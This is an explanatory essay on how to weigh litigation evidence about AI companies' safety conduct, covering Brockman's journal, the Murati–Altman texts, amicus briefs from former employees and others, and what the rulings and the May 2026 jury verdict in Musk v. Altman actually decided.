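In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1948), executives accused of fixing prices denied at trial that they had acted together. The Supreme Court said it could give such testimony "little weight" where it conflicted with documents written at the time. Unlike the witnesses, most of the people who wrote the original letters did not know which statements would help at trial.

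Honest witnesses also misremember what they used to think. The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) studied Americans who answered questions about political issues in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also tried to recall their earlier answers. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to their 1973 answers. Brockman testified about his 2017 intentions roughly nine years later.

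There are good objections to relying on old documents, however. People write in private journals to work out what they think, and may change their minds the same day. A chat message leaves out whatever both people already knew, and its sender is usually trying to influence the reader.

People also write differently when they expect a lawsuit. For years, Google automatically deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them, and it advised staff to copy lawyers on some sensitive emails. In his 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. If a company trains its staff to write carefully, a lack of incriminating documents is therefore weak evidence that it behaved well.

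### What Brockman wrote in 2017

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 and testified that he wrote it for himself. That makes it good evidence of what he was thinking, but it also means he had no reason to explain himself.

In September 2017, talks about creating a for-profit OpenAI broke down over how much control Musk would have. The Ringer (2026) prints the emails that followed. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Altman's email is better evidence than Brockman's journal of what Altman told Musk, though the journal is better evidence of what Brockman privately wanted. But Altman was writing to a donor who had just threatened to withdraw his funding.

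On November 6, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide his plans. The judge wrote in her summary judgment ruling that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive, but at that stage she had to read the evidence in Musk's favor. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes the passage from her ruling.

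The day after the ruling, OpenAI published a longer version of Brockman's entry in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Right after the line about a lie, he had drafted something else to tell Musk: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". Brockman seems to have been deciding not to make a promise he might break, which is almost the opposite of what the filing implied.

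Brockman probably wrote the line about a lie before a meeting with Musk, as a plan. Cohen reports that Brockman wrote the entry partly before the meeting and partly after it, and in OpenAI's longer version the line comes well before Brockman's account of what Musk said. Fortune (2026) instead places the passage after the meeting, where it reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. That order would make the passage close to a confession.

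Another line is worse for OpenAI. Brockman imagined the fight that would follow a switch to a for-profit and wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that the founders had not been honest with him about their continuing wish for a for-profit, "just without him". Musk's lawyers cut those last three words, which suggest that Musk had known about an earlier plan that included him. Even with the words restored, Brockman was still acknowledging that Musk would be correct to say they hadn't been honest with him.

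OpenAI answers that the founders had shared their preference with Musk and his staff. Messages from the time could confirm that, but one of them is evidence against it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's associate Shivon Zilis had told him in September that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". This is Zilis's summary, and Brockman may have put it differently. The line about a lie probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk, and the "correctly" line has a ratio of perhaps 2 or 3.

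The filing treated Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call with Musk less fairly. It said Musk had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a company. The quoted words appear in the notes, but Musk was describing what OpenAI should become.

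OpenAI also quoted selectively. Its post replaces part of the November entry with an ellipsis and leaves out the September entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioning him about that sentence at trial. The sentence is strong evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich, but very weak evidence that OpenAI neglected safety, because people at careful companies also want to get rich.

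### The texts between Altman and Murati

The most famous exhibit from the trial is even less informative about safety. While Altman was briefly out of a job in November 2023, he asked Mira Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." The exchange inspired many memes, according to the AP article *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

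When Murati texted "Sam this is very bad", she was telling Altman how the talks about his return were going. Read alone, the text could be her verdict on something he had done, but the rest of the conversation rules that out. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field's report for The Verge, describes 78 texts over 14 hours, mostly about whether the board would take him back. Altman asked his question at about 2:30 on Monday morning and added that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was anxious.

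The texts are good evidence of what Murati and Altman told each other that night, but weaker evidence of what the board thought, because Murati was passing on what she had heard. She wrote that the directors had explained "why you can't be ceo", that they "don't care if everyone quits" and that they did not want his "hand on agi". The last might reflect a worry about safety, but the directors could have had other reasons for not trusting Altman with the technology. The directors' own testimony is a better source on their reasons.

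Murati also had a reason to choose her words carefully. She had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, and former director Helen Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. In the texts that Field quotes, Murati sounds like Altman's ally. She may have changed her mind, or she may not have wanted him to know what she had done. We can't tell which from messages to one person, since she would probably have written much the same in either case.

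A document from September 2022, more than a year before the crisis, is more useful. In it, Murati listed her complaints about Altman's management, apparently for Altman to read. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and that his view of a $100 million revenue goal was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". In her deposition, Murati stood by the criticisms but called her concerns "completely management related", which counts against reading them as a warning that safety came second. None of the passages that Field quotes from the texts or the 2022 document mentions a safety test or a review.

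### Documents that contradicted Musk

OpenAI's lawyers used old documents against Musk too. In November 2015, shortly before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company). This weakens any suggestion that he would never have accepted a for-profit, but it doesn't rule out a later promise from the founders, because people change their plans during negotiations.

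Older documents are usually better evidence, but Musk's testimony about his donations to OpenAI is more believable than his earlier post about them. In March 2023, he posted that he had donated about $100 million. Under oath he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He wrote the post years after his donations, to make a public point against OpenAI, while lawyers could check his sworn figure against payment records. The contradiction is good evidence that he exaggerates in public, but hardly any evidence of how much he gave.

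Ars Technica reports that OpenAI's lawyer also confronted Musk about calling the company's safety team "jackasses", and got him to admit that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although his own AI company issues them. Both points make it harder to believe that he sued mainly out of concern for safety, but they don't show that OpenAI's safety work was good.

### Who chooses what the public sees

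Even Brockman's journal, which runs to hundreds of pages, became public only in selected excerpts. In January 2026, Musk's lawyers, the judge and OpenAI all quoted from it while it was under seal, so readers could not check the quotations against the full text. Both sides also argued their case outside court. OpenAI (2024) published its timeline of the dispute, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, more than a year before the trial.

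Judges decide what stays sealed. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that wants to seal papers attached to a motion about the central issues of a case needs compelling reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Good cause is enough for papers attached to most minor motions. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was fairly strict. In one March ruling, she denied most of the sealing requests and let Musk redact a single sentence, but she also told the parties to discuss how to protect Microsoft's proprietary documents. Detailed safety tests are probably among the easiest papers to justify sealing, because they may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use.

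Documents then circulate without any indication of whether a judge admitted them. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails, for example, notes only that the messages it reproduces come from *Musk v. Altman*. A reader who wants to quote one can look for it among the admitted exhibits that the lawyers had to publish each day.

A larger problem is that only companies involved in lawsuits have such a record. OpenAI's is unusually extensive because Elon Musk, one of the world's richest people and the owner of a competitor, xAI, paid lawyers to search OpenAI's files. xAI got much less attention. The judge allowed questions about its structure and its competition with OpenAI but refused to let the case become a "mini-trial about xAI". Other developers have faced suits over copyright or competition, in which lawyers mostly look for evidence unrelated to safety.

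Counting embarrassing emails is a bad way to compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google, because the count depends on which companies have been sued. Suppose two developers each have 40 internal messages in which someone complains about a rushed safety review. If a rival sues one developer and gets ten of its messages into the public record, and nobody sues the other, the public sees ten complaints at the first company and none at the second. Published test results and outside evaluations are a better basis for comparison, if the evaluators had similar access to each company.

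The search through OpenAI's files may count slightly in the company's favor. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law had seen no "smoking-gun document". Musk's lawyers argued that money had displaced safety, so they would have wanted to show jurors an email in which an executive ordered staff to skip a dangerous-capability test. If they searched thoroughly and found nothing like that, such an email is somewhat less likely to exist. This is weak evidence, because the lawyers may have searched mainly for messages about money and control.

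Comparing OpenAI with its own past may also become harder. Brockman testified that he stopped writing about the company in his journal in 2023, though he did not say why. Executives at other AI companies saw lawyers read from that journal to a jury and will probably write less down too, so fewer damaging emails in the next lawsuit may only mean that people were more careful about what they wrote.

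## Amicus briefs by insiders and experts

An amicus brief is an argument that someone outside the case submits to the court. The name comes from the Latin for "friend of the court", but the person who submits it (the amicus, plural amici) usually wants one side to win. Sutskever had to spend a day explaining where his claims about Altman came from, but amici don't face such questions or swear to the facts in their briefs. Yet in AI cases, amici have included people who helped build the models, so their briefs can contain information that few others know.

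### Who may file one

*The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), by the law professor Allison Orr Larsen, describes the early English amicus as a neutral lawyer who happened to be in the courtroom and reminded the judge of forgotten cases. Today motivated interest groups write many amicus briefs, often in coordination with one of the parties.

Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs amicus briefs in the federal appeals courts. The federal government and the states can file without consent or permission. Others have traditionally needed either the consent of every party or the court's permission, and the court can reject a brief that would disqualify a judge. An amicus normally files within a week after the side it supports files its brief. The opponent can respond in its own brief, but it gets no extra words for this and usually needs the space to answer the other party's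 arguments. The Supreme Court has its own rules and stopped requiring consent or permission in 2023.

Under Rule 29, most amici must also disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and whether a party or an outsider helped pay for it. For years the funding disclosure covered only money meant for the brief, so a company could supply most of a group's budget without the court knowing. In 2024 the judiciary's rules committee proposed making amici name any party that had provided a quarter or more of their annual revenue. An amicus's funding is worth checking for any brief about AI, since AI companies and their investors fund some of the groups that write about AI policy.

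No national rule covers amicus briefs in civil cases in the trial courts, so in *Musk v. Altman* Judge Gonzalez Rogers decides whether to accept them. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) quotes earlier rulings, including one of hers, that trial judges have "broad discretion" over amici and generally let them file.

### Two kinds of fact

Lawyers distinguish general facts about the world from facts about what a particular party did. "Language models sometimes invent sources" is a general fact, which any competent researcher can check without seeing a company's files. "This company released a model before its safety board had reviewed it" is a fact about a party, and checking it requires a witness or an internal document, which the company could normally challenge.

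Judges often welcome amicus briefs that supply general facts. Larsen looked up every citation of an amicus brief in Supreme Court opinions from 2008 to 2013, including dissents, and picked out those that supported a general factual claim. Larsen (2019) repeated the count for the next five years.

| | 2008 to 2013 | October 2013 to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of amicus briefs | 606 | 548 |
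| Citations for a general fact | 124 (20%) | 277 (about 50%) |
| Of these, facts that no party contested | 72% | 93% |
| Of these, citations that gave no source except the brief | 61% | 63% |

In the first period, the justices used most of these facts to help answer a question they had to decide. Larsen counted 97 of 124, and the strictest of three readers counted 75. In the second period, only 15 of the 277 citations came with evidence from the case itself.

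A factual claim that nobody contested may be true, or too minor to argue about. Larsen searched the parties' briefs for the amicus's name and for keywords, which could miss replies that used other words. The figures are good evidence that factual claims in amicus briefs get little checking, but they don't measure how many were wrong.

Larsen's evidence of weak sources is a handful of case studies, which can't show how common the problem is. In a 2013 copyright case, Justice Breyer cited a library association's brief for the claim that American libraries hold at least 200 million books published abroad. The brief had taken the number from a blog post by an employee of a library cooperative, who wrote that someone had recently asked the cooperative for an estimate. In a 2011 case about background checks at NASA, Justice Alito relied on an industry group's brief that said, without giving a source,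 that 88 percent of American companies run such checks on employees. Either number could be right, but no lawyer got to ask how it was calculated.

Larsen also discusses a case that is closer to the problem with AI companies, although the brief came from a party rather than an amicus. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the federal government told the Supreme Court that it had a "policy and practice" of helping deported people return if they later won their appeals, and Chief Justice Roberts repeated this in the Court's opinion. This surprised immigration lawyers whose clients had won but could not get back, and they sued for the records behind the statement. A court ordered the government to hand over internal emails, and the government then admitted that it had no such uniform practice. Its lawyers had good reputations and would appear before the same justices again, yet they still misdescribed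 their own client's practice. An AI company's brief describing its own release reviews deserves caution for the same reason.

### What twelve former employees told the court

On April 11, 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked Gonzalez Rogers to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. They had been at the company at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, and most had worked in AI safety research or policy. OpenAI was then planning to move control of its business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The former employees argued that this would "fundamentally violate" the nonprofit's mission. The filing included Todor Markov's declaration.

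Part of the brief concerned the OpenAI Charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious competitor that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes the brief's prediction that for-profit shareholders would want the company to race ahead instead, "potentially cutting corners on safety". Anyone can read the Charter, and anyone who understands how investors behave can judge the prediction, so the former employees' signatures add little here. OpenAI dropped that version of the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

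The claims about recruitment depend more on the people who signed. According to The Decoder, the brief alleged that OpenAI used nonprofit control to attract people who worried about AI safety, and that some of them turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. Each signatory knows firsthand what a recruiter told them and why they took the job, but knows less about everyone else. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports the broader claim that many employees joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them. That is probably true, but the signatories would have learned much of it from talking to colleagues, most of whom presumably worked on safety too.

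The most specific claim is about a staff meeting around the end of 2020. According to Firstpost's summary of the brief, Altman told employees that the nonprofit's governance was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit. As with the meeting that Markov described, many colleagues could have contradicted a false account. But the brief was filed on behalf of all twelve signatories, and they can't all have been at the meeting, because one of them, Rosie Campbell (Rosemary in the filing), joined OpenAI in 2021. A proper declaration about the meeting would have come from someone who attended and would have stated that they were there.

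OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the new company would have the same legal structure as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. The reply addressed the argument about the restructuring but did not deny the account of the meeting. That is only weak evidence for the account, since companies rarely answer an accusation point by point in a press statement. Altman's testimony to the U.S. Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors, is better support, because it makes it plausible that he told his staff something similar.

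It seems safe to believe that OpenAI's leaders presented nonprofit control to staff as a safeguard. The brief is therefore some evidence of what OpenAI promised, but much less of its safety conduct. Executives can praise the nonprofit's oversight whether the company tests its models well or badly.

### Why the judge refused it and accepted Encode's

Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in a footnote to her order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide. At that stage a judge already assumes the complaint's facts are true, so support from twelve more people could not have changed the result. Her refusal is no evidence that the brief was wrong, because she would have had the same reason to refuse an accurate one.

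Musk's lawyers also had a proper way to get these facts into the case: they could call the former employees as witnesses, which would let OpenAI question them. A year later they called Campbell. Her testimony about the release in India bears more directly on safety conduct than anything Altman said about governance. She also made a concession about xAI, which a brief supporting Musk would very likely have left out.

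Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, had asked to file its own brief in December 2024, and the judge accepted it. Musk's side agreed to the request but OpenAI and Microsoft did not, so the parties' consent doesn't explain the difference.

Encode's brief also included facts. It cited a Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It quoted OpenAI's tax filings and Charter. It also quoted an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI itself had published, in which Altman said the company's structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

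The judge probably accepted Encode's brief mainly because of its timing. Musk was then asking for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring until the trial. Before granting one, a judge considers evidence and, when the effects reach beyond the parties, the public interest, which was Encode's subject. Encode's facts also came from public documents, so nobody needed to question its members about what they had seen. The judge still denied the injunction in March 2025, so accepting a brief doesn't mean agreeing with it.

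For a reader interested in OpenAI's safety conduct, the brief is most useful for the sources it cites. Altman's text is good evidence that he saw the power to cancel equity as a safety measure, but Encode's citing it doesn't make that evidence stronger. The text doesn't show that the board was ever close to using the power, or that it would have known when to. Encode also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The pollster, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, was founded partly to advocate for AI policies, and Larsen worries about sources of this kind. Even a perfect poll would measure only what voters fear, and most voters have never seen a safety test.

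### When competitors' employees backed Anthropic

On March 9, 2026, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War. They filed it within hours of Anthropic's lawsuit, according to *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026). The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The employees signed in a personal capacity, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), so the brief does not give either company's position.

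The signatories' most useful claim, as *Anthropic sues US over blacklisting* summarizes it, was that current AI models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. People who build large models see failures that outsiders don't, and models from different companies tend to share weaknesses. This expert opinion about models in general therefore makes it more believable that Anthropic had a technical reason for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. But employees of OpenAI and Google would not normally see Anthropic's internal test results, so the brief is almost no evidence of what those tests found or whether Anthropic ran them well.

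The employees who signed the brief had less expertise on some other points. The brief says that punishing Anthropic "will undoubtedly have consequences" for American competitiveness, but skill at training models gives no special ability to forecast how an industry will fare. Gizmodo reports that they also argued Anthropic was right to keep to its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is partly a moral judgment, and an engineer's view of it may be thoughtful but has no special authority. The employees also argued that the government's action would discourage professionals from debating AI's risks. Each could have said firsthand whether they had hesitated to speak. More than 30 of them signed, which suggests that the debate had not stopped, though more cautious colleagues may have kept quiet.

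None of these arguments required knowledge of the negotiations. Sarah Heck was in the room, so her declaration is far better evidence of what Secretary Hegseth said to Anthropic than the opinion of any number of people at Google.

The signatories are probably sincere, because they were defending a competitor against their own company's customer. Their employers compete with Anthropic, and OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks with Anthropic collapsing. But Nolan also reports that nearly 900 people at the two companies had signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The brief seems to reflect a view already common among employees there, and colleagues who disagreed had no reason to sign, so we can't use it to estimate what most AI researchers think.

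Other amici in the dispute had different expertise. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, asked the federal appeals court in Washington for permission to file a brief, citing their past work on surveillance cases such as *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*. That experience is a good reason to listen to them on how the law treats mass surveillance, but it gives them no insight into how Claude behaves.

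One of the more informative statements from that month about OpenAI's own conduct came from outside the court papers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since 2024, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her claim about how OpenAI made the decision is more credible because she was senior enough to have seen some of the process and gave up her job over it. It would be stronger evidence if she had said which discussions she took part in.

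### Does it matter that nobody swore to it?

An amicus brief has almost no value as evidence in a courtroom, because it is not on the list of things that jurors may rely on. Readers outside court aren't bound by that list, and a brief can be evidence for them even though it is unsworn. Brockman's journal was also unsworn when he wrote it, and it is still among the best evidence in the case.

The experiments on oaths suggest that swearing roughly doubles the odds that a speaker is sincere. If a reader would give a likelihood ratio of 10 to a former employee's sworn account of a meeting they attended, 5 might be fair for the same account unsworn. The unsworn account would still be useful, since it would raise a claim that started at 50 percent to about 83 percent, compared with 91 percent for the sworn one.

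The lack of questioning weakens the brief more than the lack of an oath. A lawyer with ten minutes could have asked each of the twelve former employees whether they were at the 2020 meeting, what words they remembered and whether they had discussed it with the others. Without those answers, a reader has to guess how many of them were at the meeting and how many are repeating what a witness told them.

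People outside the legal profession are more likely to overrate a statement by twelve named insiders who risk their careers, whatever form it takes. The signatures are not independent evidence, because all twelve people signed one text that lawyers had prepared, and anyone who remembered things differently could decline to sign. If the signatures were independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of only 3, their combined ratio would be more than 500,000, which is absurd. By 2025, OpenAI had enough former employees that a determined organizer could probably have found a dozen critics even if most people had left happy.

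This matters a lot for the broad charge that OpenAI betrayed its mission, because disappointed people are more likely to sign such a statement. It matters less for the account of the 2020 meeting, because many other people were there.

The risk was real but varied among the signatories. Markov told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that "a large fraction of my life's savings" was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot if Musk won. That offsets some of the suspicion that his job at Anthropic might raise. Some of the others had already criticized OpenAI in public and probably had less to lose by doing it again. Speaking out against a large developer can also earn respect in AI safety research, where many of the signatories had made their careers.

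Taking even a large personal risk mainly shows that someone believes what they are saying. Sutskever took a risk when he sent his memo to the board, and he sincerely passed on stories he had not checked. A signatory's statement deserves weight to the extent that the signatory saw or heard what they describe firsthand and had something to lose by getting it wrong.

The brief deserves no more belief than the same text would if the same twelve people had published it on a blog under their own names. An accusation may even be legally safer in a brief than on a blog, because California protects statements made in lawsuits. A one-page sworn statement from a signatory who attended the 2020 meeting would be stronger evidence about that meeting than the other eleven signatures.

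## What court rulings, verdicts and settlements establish

Most rulings before trial decide narrower questions than whether the alleged facts are true, and even a verdict covers only the questions on the verdict form. Readers tend to treat a ruling as proof of the facts because it comes from someone with no stake in the case, unlike a complaint, an executive's declaration or a brief by former employees.

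| Outcome | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss denied | If the allegations are true, would the law offer a remedy? |
| Preliminary injunction denied | Is the plaintiff's case strong and urgent enough to stop the defendant before trial? |
| Summary judgment denied | Could a reasonable jury side with the party that opposed the motion? |
| Verdict | Whatever the verdict form asks |
| Settlement | None, because the parties end the case themselves |

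### The early rulings

In May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of Musk's claims and let others continue, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025). She had to assume that his factual allegations were true, so her ruling is not evidence for them.

A successful motion to dismiss doesn't clear the defendant either. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a separate trade secrets suit that Musk's company xAI brought against OpenAI. Even after rewriting its complaint, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The judge did not decide that OpenAI had behaved properly, but the dismissal is modest evidence that xAI had nothing solid, because it had two chances and a strong incentive to include what it knew.

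Gonzalez Rogers had already looked at some evidence in March 2025, when she denied Musk a preliminary injunction to halt OpenAI's restructuring. To get one, Musk had to show, among other things, that he was likely to win. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called some emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, and considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She also saw signs that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

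Commentators disagreed about who had won. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed the view that the order was much worse for OpenAI than it looked. The judge's "toss-up" most naturally means about 50 percent, and she reached that view seven months before Sutskever's deposition, so it would have been reasonable to expect her opinion to move a long way in either direction.

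### The order that sent the case to trial

The January 2026 order is easier to misread because it discusses the evidence at length. At a hearing on January 7, Gonzalez Rogers said there was "plenty of evidence" suggesting that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure (China Daily, 2026). Her written ruling followed on January 15 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The rules for summary judgment required her to view all the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk and draw every justified inference in his favor.

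In the line journalists quoted most, the judge wrote that Musk had "identified considerable evidence raising a triable issue of fact" that Microsoft actually knew of wrongdoing rather than vaguely suspecting it. A triable issue is one that a jury could reasonably decide either way. Her main example was an early 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open project so it could become a closed, for-profit one. She also cited notes of a 2020 meeting at which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of needing to think through Musk's view of a "closed" OpenAI.

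In the same passage, the judge accepted that there might be no deposition testimony that anyone had told Microsoft about duties owed to Musk. Scott's email is good evidence that he saw a possible problem with the donors, whether or not a judge quoted it. The ruling adds only that a reasonable jury could have found against Microsoft. The alleged wrongdoing was a breach of duties to donors, so the phrase "considerable evidence" does not apply to how either company reviewed its models.

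Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg that the ruling "confirms" there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" to Musk. The judge had written only that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive, and she sent the fraud claims to trial because the two sides had "competing narratives". But those claims were no longer in the case when the trial began, so no judge or jury decided whether the assurances were knowingly false.

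Even the background section of a ruling can repeat one side's version of events. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court described its background facts as undisputed unless otherwise noted, then reported that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Musk's lawyers had quoted those words misleadingly from Brockman's notes. In a footnote, the court added that the parties might still disagree about how the facts were framed, but anyone who quotes the section as a finding will probably miss the footnote.

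A denied summary judgment motion still establishes more than a denied motion to dismiss, because the plaintiff has had to produce some evidence. A granted one establishes even more. Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, partly because he cited no evidence that Microsoft had obtained any benefit directly from him. Musk had been through discovery by then, so it is fairly safe to conclude that he had none.

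### What jurors could hear about safety

The judge in *Musk v. Altman* tried to keep the dangers of AI out of the trial. She told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to an AP report carried in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). She also remarked that Musk, despite those risks, was building a company in the same field.

Her treatment of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shows where she drew the line. Musk's side hired him as its expert on AI safety, and he offered four opinions:

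1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks.
3. Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the first three and excluded the last. Russell's report had cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt those numbers. The judge held that an expert may not simply repeat what others have said, and that the unsupported numbers could unfairly prejudice the jury. Her decision is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely or unlikely.

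All four of Russell's opinions were about AI in general. OpenAI objected that he had no opinion on its own safety practices, and the judge answered that his testimony could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken charitable commitments by pursuing profit. According to Wang, Russell testified about dangers including discrimination and lost jobs, and said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. That advantage may help explain why a company would hurry, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped a test. David Schizer did give an opinion on OpenAI's safety reviews, but he had to assume the facts behind it.

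Jurors heard about OpenAI's safety conduct mainly from people who had worked there or sat on its board. Neither side had to prove or disprove that testimony, because the case was a dispute over a charity.

### The verdict of May 18

The verdict form had eight questions, and MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted before the verdict that the questions about timing could end the jury's work early. Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits* reports that jurors checked "YES" to say that Musk had sued too late on the charitable trust claim, and did the same on the unjust enrichment claim. Under the form's instructions, those answers ended their work. They had heard more than 20 witnesses and deliberated for less than two hours.

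Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explains that, because he sued OpenAI on August 5, 2024, the jury had to decide whether he knew or should have known of the trust claim before August 5, 2021, and of the enrichment claim before August 5, 2022. Musk said Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 made him realize what had happened. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary it had announced in 2019.

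Rosie Campbell told the jury about the Bing release in India and the closing of OpenAI's safety teams, both of which happened after these two dates. Jurors could therefore answer the questions about timing without deciding whether her testimony was true. They would probably have reached the same verdict whether OpenAI had reviewed every model perfectly or reviewed none, so the May 18 verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives readers no reason to find Campbell more or less believable.

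Both sides nevertheless claimed that the result supported them on the merits. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive", that jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", and that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). In The American Lawyer (2026), OpenAI's side says that it used one argument to show that the claims were both late and without merit, and that "the jury agreed". The jury found that the claims were late and did not decide whether they had merit.

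Savitt was partly right, because the jury decided a question of fact. It must have rejected Musk's position that he had no reason to sue until 2023. But a person who "should have known" earlier may honestly have been slow to notice, so the verdict doesn't support Savitt's further statement that Musk held back his claims as a weapon against a competitor.

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits", which is correct. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that he then wrote that Altman and Brockman "did in fact enrich themselves by stealing a charity" and that the only open question was when. No ruling established that claim, because the merits were never decided. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo was more careful and said only that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", on which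 he thought his evidence was strong.

None of these statements mentions a safety review. Molo argued in closing that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to safety after the 2023 deal, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*. The jury did not consider that claim, so its verdict did not endorse Savitt's "mission-driven" as an answer to it.

News reports also differ on how the jury handled the claim against Microsoft. The Daily Journal says that this claim was late too. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says that jurors didn't need to consider Microsoft once the main claim had failed, which better fits the instructions on the verdict form. On either account, the jury never decided what the "considerable evidence" cited in January proved.

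### After the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, AP reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding about timing. An appeal will be difficult because appeals courts normally overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge also suggested Musk might have difficulty on appeal.

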